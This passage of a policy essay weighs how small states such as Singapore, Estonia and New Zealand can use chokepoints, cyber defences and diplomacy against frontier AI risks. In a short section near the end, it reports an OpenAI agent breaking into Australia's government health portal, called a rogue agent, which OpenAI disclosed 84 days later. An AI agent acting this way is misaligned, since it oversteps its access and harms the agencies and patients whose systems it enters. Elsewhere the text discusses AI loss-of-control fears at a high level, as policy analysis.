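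The episode showed how quickly the United States could punish countries for regulating AI, and that it had a legal tool ready, although it was not doing so in this case. Brookings expects that if middle powers built up their own AI capacity together, Washington might also attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contract terms, use its security relationships, or invoke Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. If a cooperative project is likely to draw that response, a coalition that imposed sanctions could expect a harsher one.

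China can retaliate too. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China, and European carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that no AI developer would train on, so the dispute shows that a country can do damage by withholding even basic components.

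### The threat of a tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. "We're going to put a tremendous tax on them," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or date, and said he had not yet told his officials. A new tax would normally need the approval of Congress, which the Democrats had just won in the midterm elections.

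Even so, the threat could weaken the bargaining power of every country that hopes to host American developers. A company that expects a heavy tax will accept fewer conditions from the host or will not build there. The tax would also undermine a bargain Forethought recommends, in which a country builds data centres with American developers in exchange for guaranteed access to their models.

Trump singled out a proposed data centre in Finland and said his administration would not let it go ahead. He said he wanted to keep data centres and their jobs in the United States and stay ahead of China. He did not mention that Finland had helped lead the September declaration on human control of AI. A small country could therefore lose a project without having provoked anyone.

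If the tax did take effect, it would also keep frontier computing in the United States, where other countries could not use permits to restrict it. Governments that wanted the investment would lose it, while any that only wanted to keep training runs off their territory would achieve that without having to refuse permits.

### The unsigned deal in Manila

That same week, the Philippines declined to sign an agreement that Washington wanted. In April it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme to organise AI supply chains among trusted countries, but this did not settle the terms of the main local project, a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. In July, the government still seemed determined to sign a framework agreement for the hub in November, according to *Gov’t pushes Pax Silica as Marcos Jr. puts project at center* (Silvestre, 2026).

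When Trump came to Manila in November, the American ambassador told reporters there would be no signing (Docot, 2026, *Marcos*). President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said Pax Silica was not on the agenda. Thousands had protested, some of them because the hub might displace farmers and indigenous Aeta communities and use scarce water. Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests.

This was closer to a postponement, although the Lowy Institute commentary describes it as a refusal, "for now", of data centres that would have operated under American law. *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that Marcos defended the project a few days later while stressing that he had signed nothing. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reports that trade officials were still aiming for a framework by the end of the year. The Philippine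 Senate did refuse in 1991, when it rejected a treaty that would have kept American military bases in the country.

The postponement does not seem to have harmed the Philippines much. During the same visit, the White House announced a cloud computing partnership that includes modernising the Philippine defence cloud. Delay may be safer than refusal, because Washington has nothing definite to punish and still has a reason to improve the offer.

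Smith wants the Philippines to use the time to publish the draft and to find out which companies would hire, who would pay for training and what local suppliers would learn. These are sensible demands for a host country, but none of them would affect how anyone trains or tests a model. Even a final refusal would therefore be little evidence of whether permits can restrain frontier AI development.

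### Economic suicide or a useful threat

Leicht's view that using a chokepoint would be economic suicide is convincing for a complete embargo. If China provides 20% of ASML's sales, a Dutch ban on exports to China would put that 20% at risk. To restrain American developers, the Dutch government would have to stop machines going to the factories that supply them. Those factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, buy most of the other 80%. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion, so the loss could approach €9 billion a quarter, before any American retaliation.

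Restricting exports can also harm the country that does it in slower ways. guywj warns in *The Limits of Leverage* that exploiting a chokepoint may deter people from founding companies in that country, and that a middle power has one or two chokepoints at best. Customers will also look for other suppliers. In 2019, Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean companies bought elsewhere and made more at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

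Threatening an embargo costs much less than imposing one, and the threat can work even if the other side thinks it is probably a bluff. As an invented example, suppose a halt in Dutch exports would cost the American economy $200 billion, and the Dutch demand that American developers accept outside safety tests, which would cost $2 billion. On cost alone, Washington should agree if it thinks the Dutch are more than 1% likely to carry out the threat. If the Dutch demand a stop to frontier training, which would cost $150 billion, that likelihood has to be above 75%. A barely credible threat might therefore win a small concession, but never a large one.

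The calculation leaves out how Washington might respond. It might refuse even a demand it could easily meet, to discourage others from making threats, or reply with a threat of its own, such as cutting off AI models or weapons. China's experience in 2025 suggests that the ability to withstand retaliation matters most. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the United States agreed to suspend some of its own export restrictions in return for a year's delay. The Netherlands could not expect to survive a trade war with the United States, as China could.

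Forethought suggests that middle powers threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them access to its models. It thinks they need a threat that Washington would believe, but admits that this proposal is far outside mainstream debate. Carrying out the threat would also strengthen China's developers, which makes it a poor way to restrain AI. Forethought also suggests that middle powers demand a slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks Washington might refuse.

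The threat of an embargo is therefore most useful for defence. If the United States cut the Netherlands off from frontier models for years instead of weeks, the Dutch would have less to lose by retaliating, and their threat would be easier to believe. The Dutch government might not need to state the threat, because American officials know who makes the machines. The threat is much weaker as a way to change how American developers train their models, because the Dutch would be risking their most valuable company for a benefit shared with the whole world.

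Leicht and the podcast host Danny Buerkli discussed in an interview why middle powers may have only a few years to act. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht worries that countries badly placed for an AI economy may try to slow AI down. A supplier among them that saw its position slipping away might be tempted to use its leverage before losing it, even if that did it great harm.

### What a small state can do without a chokepoint

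Small states can rarely create a chokepoint on purpose. ASML has existed since 1984, and TSMC took decades to reach its present position. EU membership gives Estonia a share of the bloc's control over market access, but no say over Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment, because each member state decides on its own export licences.

Small states have more to offer than Leicht suggests. Reed, introducing the 80,000 Hours interview with him, summarises his view that countries without economic leverage could do little if a dominant power wanted their land or a military base. But Chatham House lists affordable energy and leadership in governance among the things that can raise a country's standing in AI. New Zealand gets most of its electricity from renewable sources and could host some computing, although a developer could easily go elsewhere.

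Singapore has a rarer advantage in being able to watch the large share of the region's trade that passes through it. This is the first kind of power Farrell and Newman describe, and it may be more useful to Singapore than the ability to cut anyone off. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A small state that can trace smuggled chips has something to offer Washington, and would also be useful to any future agreement limiting who can have large numbers of chips.

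*The Race Worth Winning* recommends "access architecture", the contracts, technical arrangements and institutions through which a country secures access to AI it does not own. After June, a small state should assume that any contract with an American developer can fail overnight. It can require its hospitals and ministries to keep their data in a form they can move to another model, and to test a replacement before they need one. An open-weight model on a domestic server would be the obvious replacement, since no foreign government can switch it off.

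These measures protect the country but do not restrain any developer. To restrain developers, a small state without a chokepoint can still use its own permits, its purchasing rules and its vote in international bodies. It also has an advantage over the Netherlands, because US lawmakers have little reason to pass a law about the exports of a country like New Zealand.

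## How far a country can protect itself from models built abroad

Being able to switch models protects a hospital from an American supplier that cuts it off, but not from criminals who use AI to break into its records. The case for adoption depends on a country being able to prepare for such attacks without restraining the developers. Leicht considers the spread of dangerous capabilities inevitable, so he would put the effort into defences. How well defences work depends on the threat. A small state can do a lot about fraud with its own laws, but much less about a pandemic that begins abroad.

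### Cyberattacks

In April 2026, Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic's Mythos* (Stephens, 2026) reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Given instructions and network access, it could carry out attacks that would take professionals days. It did badly in some kinds of environment, and AISI concluded that the model could break into systems with weak security. AISI advised getting the basics right, such as installing security updates regularly.

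Installing updates quickly has become more urgent. Attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Devcore, a Taiwanese security company, told Stephens that turning this kind of analysis into a working attack used to take days and now takes minutes.

Suppose a hospital installs updates every 30 days and attackers need 20 days to work out an attack from an update. If updates come out at random points in the hospital's cycle, each flaw leaves it exposed for an average of 1.7 days. If attackers need only minutes, the average rises to 15 days. The hospital could cut this to 3.5 days by updating weekly, or to half a day by updating daily. It would need more technicians to do this, but it would not need permission from a foreign AI developer.

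Faster updating does not help with flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and some systems are hard to update. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stephens, says that many power plants and water systems have gone years without updates because changing one part can make others fail. Devcore worries most about routers, printers and medical devices, whose makers often lack the staff to fix flaws quickly.

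A small state can set security conditions on devices sold in its market. Singapore, for example, will require every home router sold there to meet a security standard by the end of 2027. Foreign manufacturers must comply to sell routers there, but complying is much cheaper than changing how a frontier model is trained.

### Who received Mythos for defence

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries. These included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and companies that maintain software used around the world.

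Anthropic did not name the countries. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, listed fifteen:

- Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance;
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland;
- India, Japan and South Korea.

NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. ENISA was the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Canada's government confirmed it had access through its national cybersecurity centre, as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports.

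New Zealand is the only clear small state on the list, and it is probably there because of the intelligence alliance, since its market is tiny. Singapore and Estonia are not on the list, though it may be incomplete, and Estonia could benefit indirectly through NATO and ENISA. Investment does not seem to have secured access for Singapore. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*), but the Singapore government had no access to Mythos in May.

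Countries that had access could also lose it. Ten days after the announcement, a US export-control order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, as ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes. The other suppliers governments could turn to were American too. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI offered banks in Britain and Japan its own cyber-defence model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and that Japan accepted.

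A country without access to Anthropic's Mythos model still gets much of the benefit. By June, Anthropic's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Mozilla had fixed 271 in its Firefox browser. An Estonian who updates Firefox gets those fixes even if Estonia has no access to the model. But Estonian engineers have to find the flaws in the software Estonia wrote for its own tax office, using the best model they can get.

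Anthropic says models now find software flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them. A country with weaker AI and enough engineers to do this work might therefore be safer than one with Mythos and a backlog of thousands of reports.

Countries can share some of this work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. The argument applies even more to small states, which have fewer specialists. Estonia, which suffered a state-linked cyberattack in 2007, now hosts NATO's cyber defence centre, RSIS notes. New Zealand and the other Five Eyes members jointly warned on 22 June that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

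A coalition that shares warnings about attacks is much easier to hold together than one that imposes sanctions. If Estonia warns Finland about an attack, both countries are safer, and the United States has no reason to object.

### What Singapore has built

Singapore has had to prepare without Mythos. In a parliamentary answer on 5 May, *MDDI's Response to PQ on AI-enabled Cybersecurity Risks*, the digital ministry MDDI (2026) said it knew of no local bank with access and did not assume that it would always get frontier models early. It set five priorities for organisations:

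1. Reassess their risks, because attackers now exploit flaws sooner after discovery.
2. List all their equipment and software, including forgotten systems that are still online.
3. Install updates faster and monitor continuously.
4. Control their own use of AI, especially where it connects to sensitive data.
5. Use AI in their defences.

The government sent these expectations to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure, and it has legal powers to enforce some of them. It is also developing its own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, so that it does not depend on any one outside supplier.

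The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) describes the other measures, many of which predate Mythos. All operators of critical infrastructure must obtain a cybersecurity certificate by the end of 2027. Nearly 500 people from the agency, the armed forces and 11 critical sectors took part in a national exercise in 2025. Small firms can get help after an attack, and the government pays up to 70% of the cost of a security adviser for those that qualify.

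In 2025, a sophisticated hacking group tried to break into all four of Singapore's major telecoms operators. The government's largest ever cyber response contained the attack without any disruption to services, and investigators found no evidence that customer data had leaked. This is good evidence that a small state can defend itself against skilled attackers who concentrate on a few important companies. AI could create a different problem by letting less skilled attackers go after thousands of companies at once. Ransomware cases in Singapore rose from 159 to 165 in 2025, and small and medium-sized firms were hit disproportionately. By early 2026, just over 800 organisations had the government's basic cybersecurity certificate, a tiny fraction of the country's businesses.

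The total cost is hard to know because much of it falls on private companies. One published figure is the S$5.6 million (about $4.4 million) that 13 companies received in November 2026 to develop defences against AI-enabled and quantum risks, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Releases*. Estonia or New Zealand could afford a grant programme of this size, but may not have enough skilled staff to run a comparable national response.

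Singapore still depends on foreign AI for part of its defence. Its October strategy relies on the "best available" models, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026), and more than 1,500 government technology staff use Anthropic's Claude Code to build and maintain digital services. After the June cut-off, The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) warned that a country can use AI widely and still be vulnerable if critical systems rely on a few foreign suppliers.

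Estonia could use "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, to rehearse for an outage or an attack. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), Tauno Otto, an engineering professor, recommends using them to simulate cyberattacks and practise keeping services running. His colleague Rain Ottis adds that AI can help analyse a crisis, but a person should make the final decision.

### Fraud and impersonation

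AI makes it easy to impersonate people. It can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. In a 2024 case cited by MDDI, criminals faked a video call from a multinational company's finance chief and persuaded an employee to transfer $25.6 million.

Countries can defend themselves against AI impersonation fraud without controlling the AI, because the criminals still have to move money through a bank. Companies can require a second person to approve large transfers, or require employees to confirm requests by calling a known number. Banks can check that the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, as banks in New Zealand and the euro area, including Estonia, now do. They can also delay unusual payments. These checks work equally well against human and AI impersonators, but they slow honest customers and do not help when the account belongs to the criminal's accomplice.

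Governments can push banks to do more to prevent scams. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. Singapore's police have been able to order a bank to block a suspected victim's transfers since July 2025, even if the victim insists on paying. Scam victims in Singapore lost at least S$1.1 billion in 2024. Preventing 1% of that would save S$11 million a year, about twice the value of the November grants.

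In March 2026, Singapore also began making simulated scam calls, in which AI-enabled callers pose as government officials, to teach people to recognise real ones. Reported phishing attempts fell by 21% in 2025, to about 4,800, but people may not notice, and so not report, the most convincing messages.

Foreign companies still matter because many scams begin on their platforms. In September 2025, Singapore ordered Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. A small state can therefore put legal pressure on a large foreign platform, at least over what the state's residents see, but it cannot put the same pressure on someone who runs a downloaded voice-cloning model in another country.

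### Election interference

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It came out during the silence period the law requires before voting, when the media and politicians could say little in response. The leader's party lost, but there is no good way to tell whether the recording affected the result.

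An election authority can prepare for such an episode at modest cost. It can agree in advance who will investigate a suspicious recording and how to tell voters the result, and make exceptions to election silence rules. Singapore banned realistic fake images, video and audio of candidates before its 2025 election. New Zealand's paper ballots protect the count itself, since hackers cannot alter them. Estonia must also protect online voting, which just over half of its voters used in 2023.

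Removing false material usually depends on foreign platforms. Estonia has help from the EU, which can fine large platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for failing to manage risks to elections. New Zealand has to rely on the platforms' cooperation or on its own much weaker penalties.

Private conversations with chatbots are harder to defend against, because a government can't correct false claims in a conversation it never sees. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten percentage points. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The developer might be able to detect such a campaign, unless it used an open-weight model.

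### Biological weapons

A biological attack could do far more harm than any of these, but there is less agreement about how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and others with only the internet. There was no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus from genetic material (5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others).

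These percentages amount to only four or five people in each group, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The result is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are much better at reasoning and at helping people correct mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. This precaution does not show that a novice with the model would succeed, but a government should not assume that the trial's reassuring result still holds. People with laboratory training might also gain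 more from AI than the novices did.

The main defence before an attack is to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Free screening software exists, so checking an order costs little. A small state can require suppliers on its territory to screen, and forbid its laboratories to buy from any supplier that doesn't. But this doesn't protect it from an attacker who orders DNA in another country, because a pathogen made there can cross the border.

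DNA screening tools also need updates as AI improves. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer closely resembled the known versions. Existing tools missed many of them. After an update, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. Most small states would depend on foreign experts for such updates.

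If screening fails, a country needs to detect the disease quickly. It can test wastewater, sequence samples from hospital patients and keep laboratories ready to develop a test. These measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon.

An island can also close its border, as New Zealand did in March 2020. This kept deaths from COVID-19 very low while people waited for a vaccine, but the government set up a NZ$50 billion fund to pay for its response, and the vaccine came from abroad. A deliberately released disease might spread faster or kill more people than COVID-19 did. The country would then need protective equipment and essential workers willing to keep the power on. Stockpiling masks in advance is much cheaper than trying to buy them during a pandemic.

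### How long a country has to prepare

Many of these defences take longer to build than dangerous capabilities take to spread. AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. If their estimates apply to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it at hacking by about November 2026.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first partners receive Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
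| Open-weight models match it, if AISI's estimated lag applies | August to November 2026 |
| Many other companies have similar models, by Anthropic's June forecast | By December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Singapore's deadlines for infrastructure certificates and routers | End of 2027 |

Singapore's deadlines may therefore fall more than a year after anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability. The lag is an average, and open models may take longer to match an unusually large advance. But in May, the Singapore government said that GPT-5.5 had hacking ability comparable to Mythos's and was already more widely available, and that open models would probably catch up within months. Stephens reports that a few unauthorised users also got into Mythos itself.

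Rules on developers are weakened by how quickly open models match closed ones, since a safeguard on a closed model delays the threat by only about half a year. A hospital can fix many software flaws in that time, but the delay protects only countries that use it. A small state that spent those months negotiating with Anthropic instead of updating its hospitals' systems would gain little protection.

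Some defences also take longer to prepare than others. A bank can add a payment check in months, and a ministry can shorten its update cycle in weeks. Replacing a water plant's control system takes years, so a government that waits until an open model proves dangerous will start too late. Such a government would do better to watch what the best closed models can do and plan for everyone to have the same capabilities within a year.

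### What resilience cannot do

Some defences need information that only the developer has. Singapore admitted in May that it could not test Mythos itself because it had no access to the model, and had to rely on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies. In October, it signed an agreement with Anthropic to hold technical exchanges on evaluating models. But Koh reports that Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore would get no priority access to unreleased models.

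A country may also learn late about an incident involving a model built abroad. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister complained about the delay. If the agent had taken something more sensitive, Australia would have lost nearly three months in which to warn people and fix the security flaw.

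Singapore and other countries responded by asking the developers for immediate notice. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) describes an October meeting that included officials from Estonia, Finland, China and the United States, as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said governments needed to know "in real time" because the companies would know first. He said the companies were generally cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress". A legal duty, such as the one Australia plans, would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

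Ordinary security helps against agents like OpenAI's. A rogue agent, like a human hacker, needs an unpatched flaw or a stolen password, and strict limits on what each account can open reduce the damage once it gets in. Singapore's government agencies had received no reports of such attacks by early October, but Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, told Parliament that organisations could not wait for others to tell them they were being hacked.

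Resilience offers much less protection against the loss of control that MIRI and ControlAI fear. An AI far more capable than its defenders could find flaws faster than they could fix them, and it could run on computers outside New Zealand's jurisdiction. A small state's defences would probably depend on weaker AI from the same few suppliers. If the system caused human extinction, as MIRI expects, national preparation would not help.

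Preparation would help more in a worldwide catastrophe that fell short of extinction. New Zealand grows much more food than it eats and might survive a collapse of world trade better than most countries. But its only oil refinery closed in 2022, and the country depends on imported fuel, medicines and spare parts. Stockpiles could cover months of disruption but not the permanent loss of its suppliers.

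### Whether resilience is still the best use of the money

Supporters of resilience can accept all these limits and still argue that a small state should spend its money on defences, because regulating AI at home would protect it less. A New Zealand law that closed every data centre in the country would delay frontier AI by hours at most, whereas a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whoever built the model. The country also keeps most of the benefit of what it spends, and backups, payment checks and disease surveillance would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

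Spending more on restraint makes sense only if the money would reduce the risk from superintelligence. For a small state, the obstacle is usually a lack of leverage, and New Zealand could not gain a place in negotiations between Washington and Beijing by moving money out of cyber defence. This is a problem even though preventing a tiny part of the risk may be worth more than preventing any amount of fraud, as someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone could argue.

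Another complaint is that it is unfair for taxpayers in Estonia and New Zealand to pay for defences against technology whose profits go mostly to companies in the United States and China. Leicht concedes that no middle power wants to finance defences so that American developers can move faster. He would present the spending as a response to something the country cannot control. That may persuade voters, but it gives developers no reason to reduce the costs they impose on others. Liability for damage would give them a reason, if a small state could enforce it.

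Most of what a small state can do to influence developers, such as sharing incident reports and setting purchasing rules, takes some officials' time and perhaps some goodwill in Washington, but very little of the money that hospitals and water plants need for better security.

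## Whether smaller countries can bring the great powers into an agreement

A small state can also influence developers through diplomacy, which takes few resources. The state can propose an international rule, host talks between rivals, or help work out how inspectors could check that countries keep their promises. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, argued in January 2026 that vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails and that "the major powers eventually come on board" (The Straits Times' *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026)).

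Four earlier treaties give his claim mixed support. The great powers in the table are the United States, China and Russia (or the Soviet Union).

| Agreement | Who led | Great powers | Countries that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ireland proposed it; the United States and Soviet Union drafted it | The two drafters joined at once, China in 1992 | India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons; Israel is widely believed to have them |
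| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Nordic countries, Canada and the United States | All joined | None |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Canada, Austria, Norway and campaigners | None joined | The United States almost stopped using mines; Russia has laid vast numbers in Ukraine |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others | None joined | No nuclear-armed country has disarmed |

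### Ireland's resolutions

In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the United Nations General Assembly to study how to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He withdrew the proposal after 44 countries, including the United States, abstained on part of it, but he submitted a reworded version each year. In 1959 the United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained. In 1960 they swapped positions. In December 1961 the Assembly adopted Aiken's text unanimously.

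The 1961 text asked nuclear powers not to hand over control of their weapons. This suited the United States, which could keep weapons in allied countries as long as Americans controlled them. The 1968 treaty contains much the same promise, and Ireland was the first country to ratify it.

Ireland's contribution is hard to judge because much else happened in the seven years in between. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Soviet Union also worried that West Germany would get a share in a planned NATO nuclear fleet, and the superpowers could agree on a draft only after the United States had dropped that plan. Ireland supplied an idea and some wording that the superpowers could use once they wanted a treaty for other reasons.

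The treaty also required little of the nuclear powers, which kept their own weapons while nearly everyone else promised not to build any. Mexico, Sweden and other non-aligned countries pressed for a duty to negotiate disarmament as well, which the nuclear powers have done less to honour than any other part of the treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, though American security guarantees, as well as the treaty, discouraged allies from building them.

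A similar bargain on AI would let American and Chinese companies keep training frontier models while other countries promised not to. The American and Chinese governments might like that, but it would not restrain the developers that worry smaller countries.

### Treaties without the great powers

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first drafts, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and 122 countries signed in December 1997 without waiting for the United States, Russia or China.

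The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, even though it never joined the treaty banning them. But it had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the wider campaign against mines probably influenced American conduct more than the treaty did. In 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

Russia's conduct has since driven some smaller countries out of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia, which had never joined. Finland later helped lead the September declaration on human control of AI, but it might be equally unwilling to keep an AI agreement that Russia ignored.

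The nuclear ban had even less effect on countries that did not join it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. New Zealand ratified it the next year, while Estonia, a NATO member, stayed out. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal has since grown from about 270 warheads to about 600. The ban may have had some influence on investors. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons.

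The difference between the two bans probably comes from how much the great powers value the weapons. American generals could fight most wars without anti-personnel mines, but no nuclear-armed government thinks it can do without its deterrent. If American and Chinese leaders see frontier AI as essential to their security, a ban that only smaller countries signed would probably change as little as the nuclear ban has.

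### What a cheap substitute contributes

The Montreal Protocol cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Norway, Sweden and Finland had proposed international controls in 1983. Canada, Switzerland and the United States worked with them, although American companies were among the largest CFC producers.

The United States stood to gain far more than it would spend by restricting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The cost was low because industry could replace CFCs. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation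 created a market for them. Countries could therefore agree to the treaty once substitutes were a credible prospect, before they were ready.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Frontier AI has no such substitute yet, which would have to provide most of the benefits of more capable models without the danger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses research on AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that they meet safety requirements, but says many developers treat such systems as unachievable. Letting people keep the models they already have would reduce what they lose from a halt, but they would still go without the medicines and profits they expect from better ones.

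A small state can pay for some of the research. Singapore has set aside S$1 billion for a national AI research plan, part of which covers responsible AI (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). The whole plan equals about four days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so Singapore is unlikely to find a substitute by outspending the developers, but it could pay for safety research that they neglect.

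### Hosting scientists and building verification

Singapore has so far contributed mainly as a host. In April 2025 it brought together more than a hundred AI safety scientists, including some from both the United States and China. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. Tharman said that such meetings between the two powers were no longer easy to hold, and that small, neutral countries could provide the venue.

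The scientists met again in May 2026. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's digital minister said funders had offered money for research projects on the list, and that Singapore would accredit independent AI testers. She accepted that small countries may not shape AI development individually, but thought that together they could influence "norms, standards and expectations".

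Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members, or 56% of the UN's 193 countries. If they all voted together, they could pass an ordinary General Assembly resolution, though they would need 21 more votes for the two-thirds majority that important questions require. The resolution would not be binding, but neither was Ireland's 1961 resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons, which helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The harder part would be getting 108 governments to agree, since some want foreign data centres and others rely on American or Chinese protection.

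Hosting gives a country little control over what its guests decide. Finland and Austria hosted the talks that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but the Americans and Soviets wrote it. A country that hosts a meeting of scientists has slightly more influence, because it can help choose the participants and the subjects. The Singapore Consensus may affect what researchers study, but it does not oblige any company to train models differently.

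Britain, a middle power, has had more influence through its expertise. It started the International AI Safety Report, which is written by about 100 experts and has an advisory panel that includes American and Chinese representatives (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment wrote in July 2026 that Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos when the model was first released. American and Chinese officials are more likely to agree on limits if they accept the same evidence about the danger.

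Smaller countries have also developed verification methods before the great powers were ready to use them. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international disarmament committee set up a group of seismologists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. The group's work helped shape the monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty, and that network has detected every North Korean nuclear test. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

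An AI agreement would need similar methods for checking computing. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an old one, without learning its owner's secrets. Singapore or Estonia could offer a data centre for testing such methods. Good methods would remove one excuse for refusing an agreement, but they would not give either power a reason to want one.

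### The talks of September to November 2026

On 20 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said middle powers had an important role in reducing the risks of AI. But he called the United States and China "the big two giants" and asked them to cooperate (Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026)). Within days, he joined the declaration that Finland and Norway led at the United Nations.

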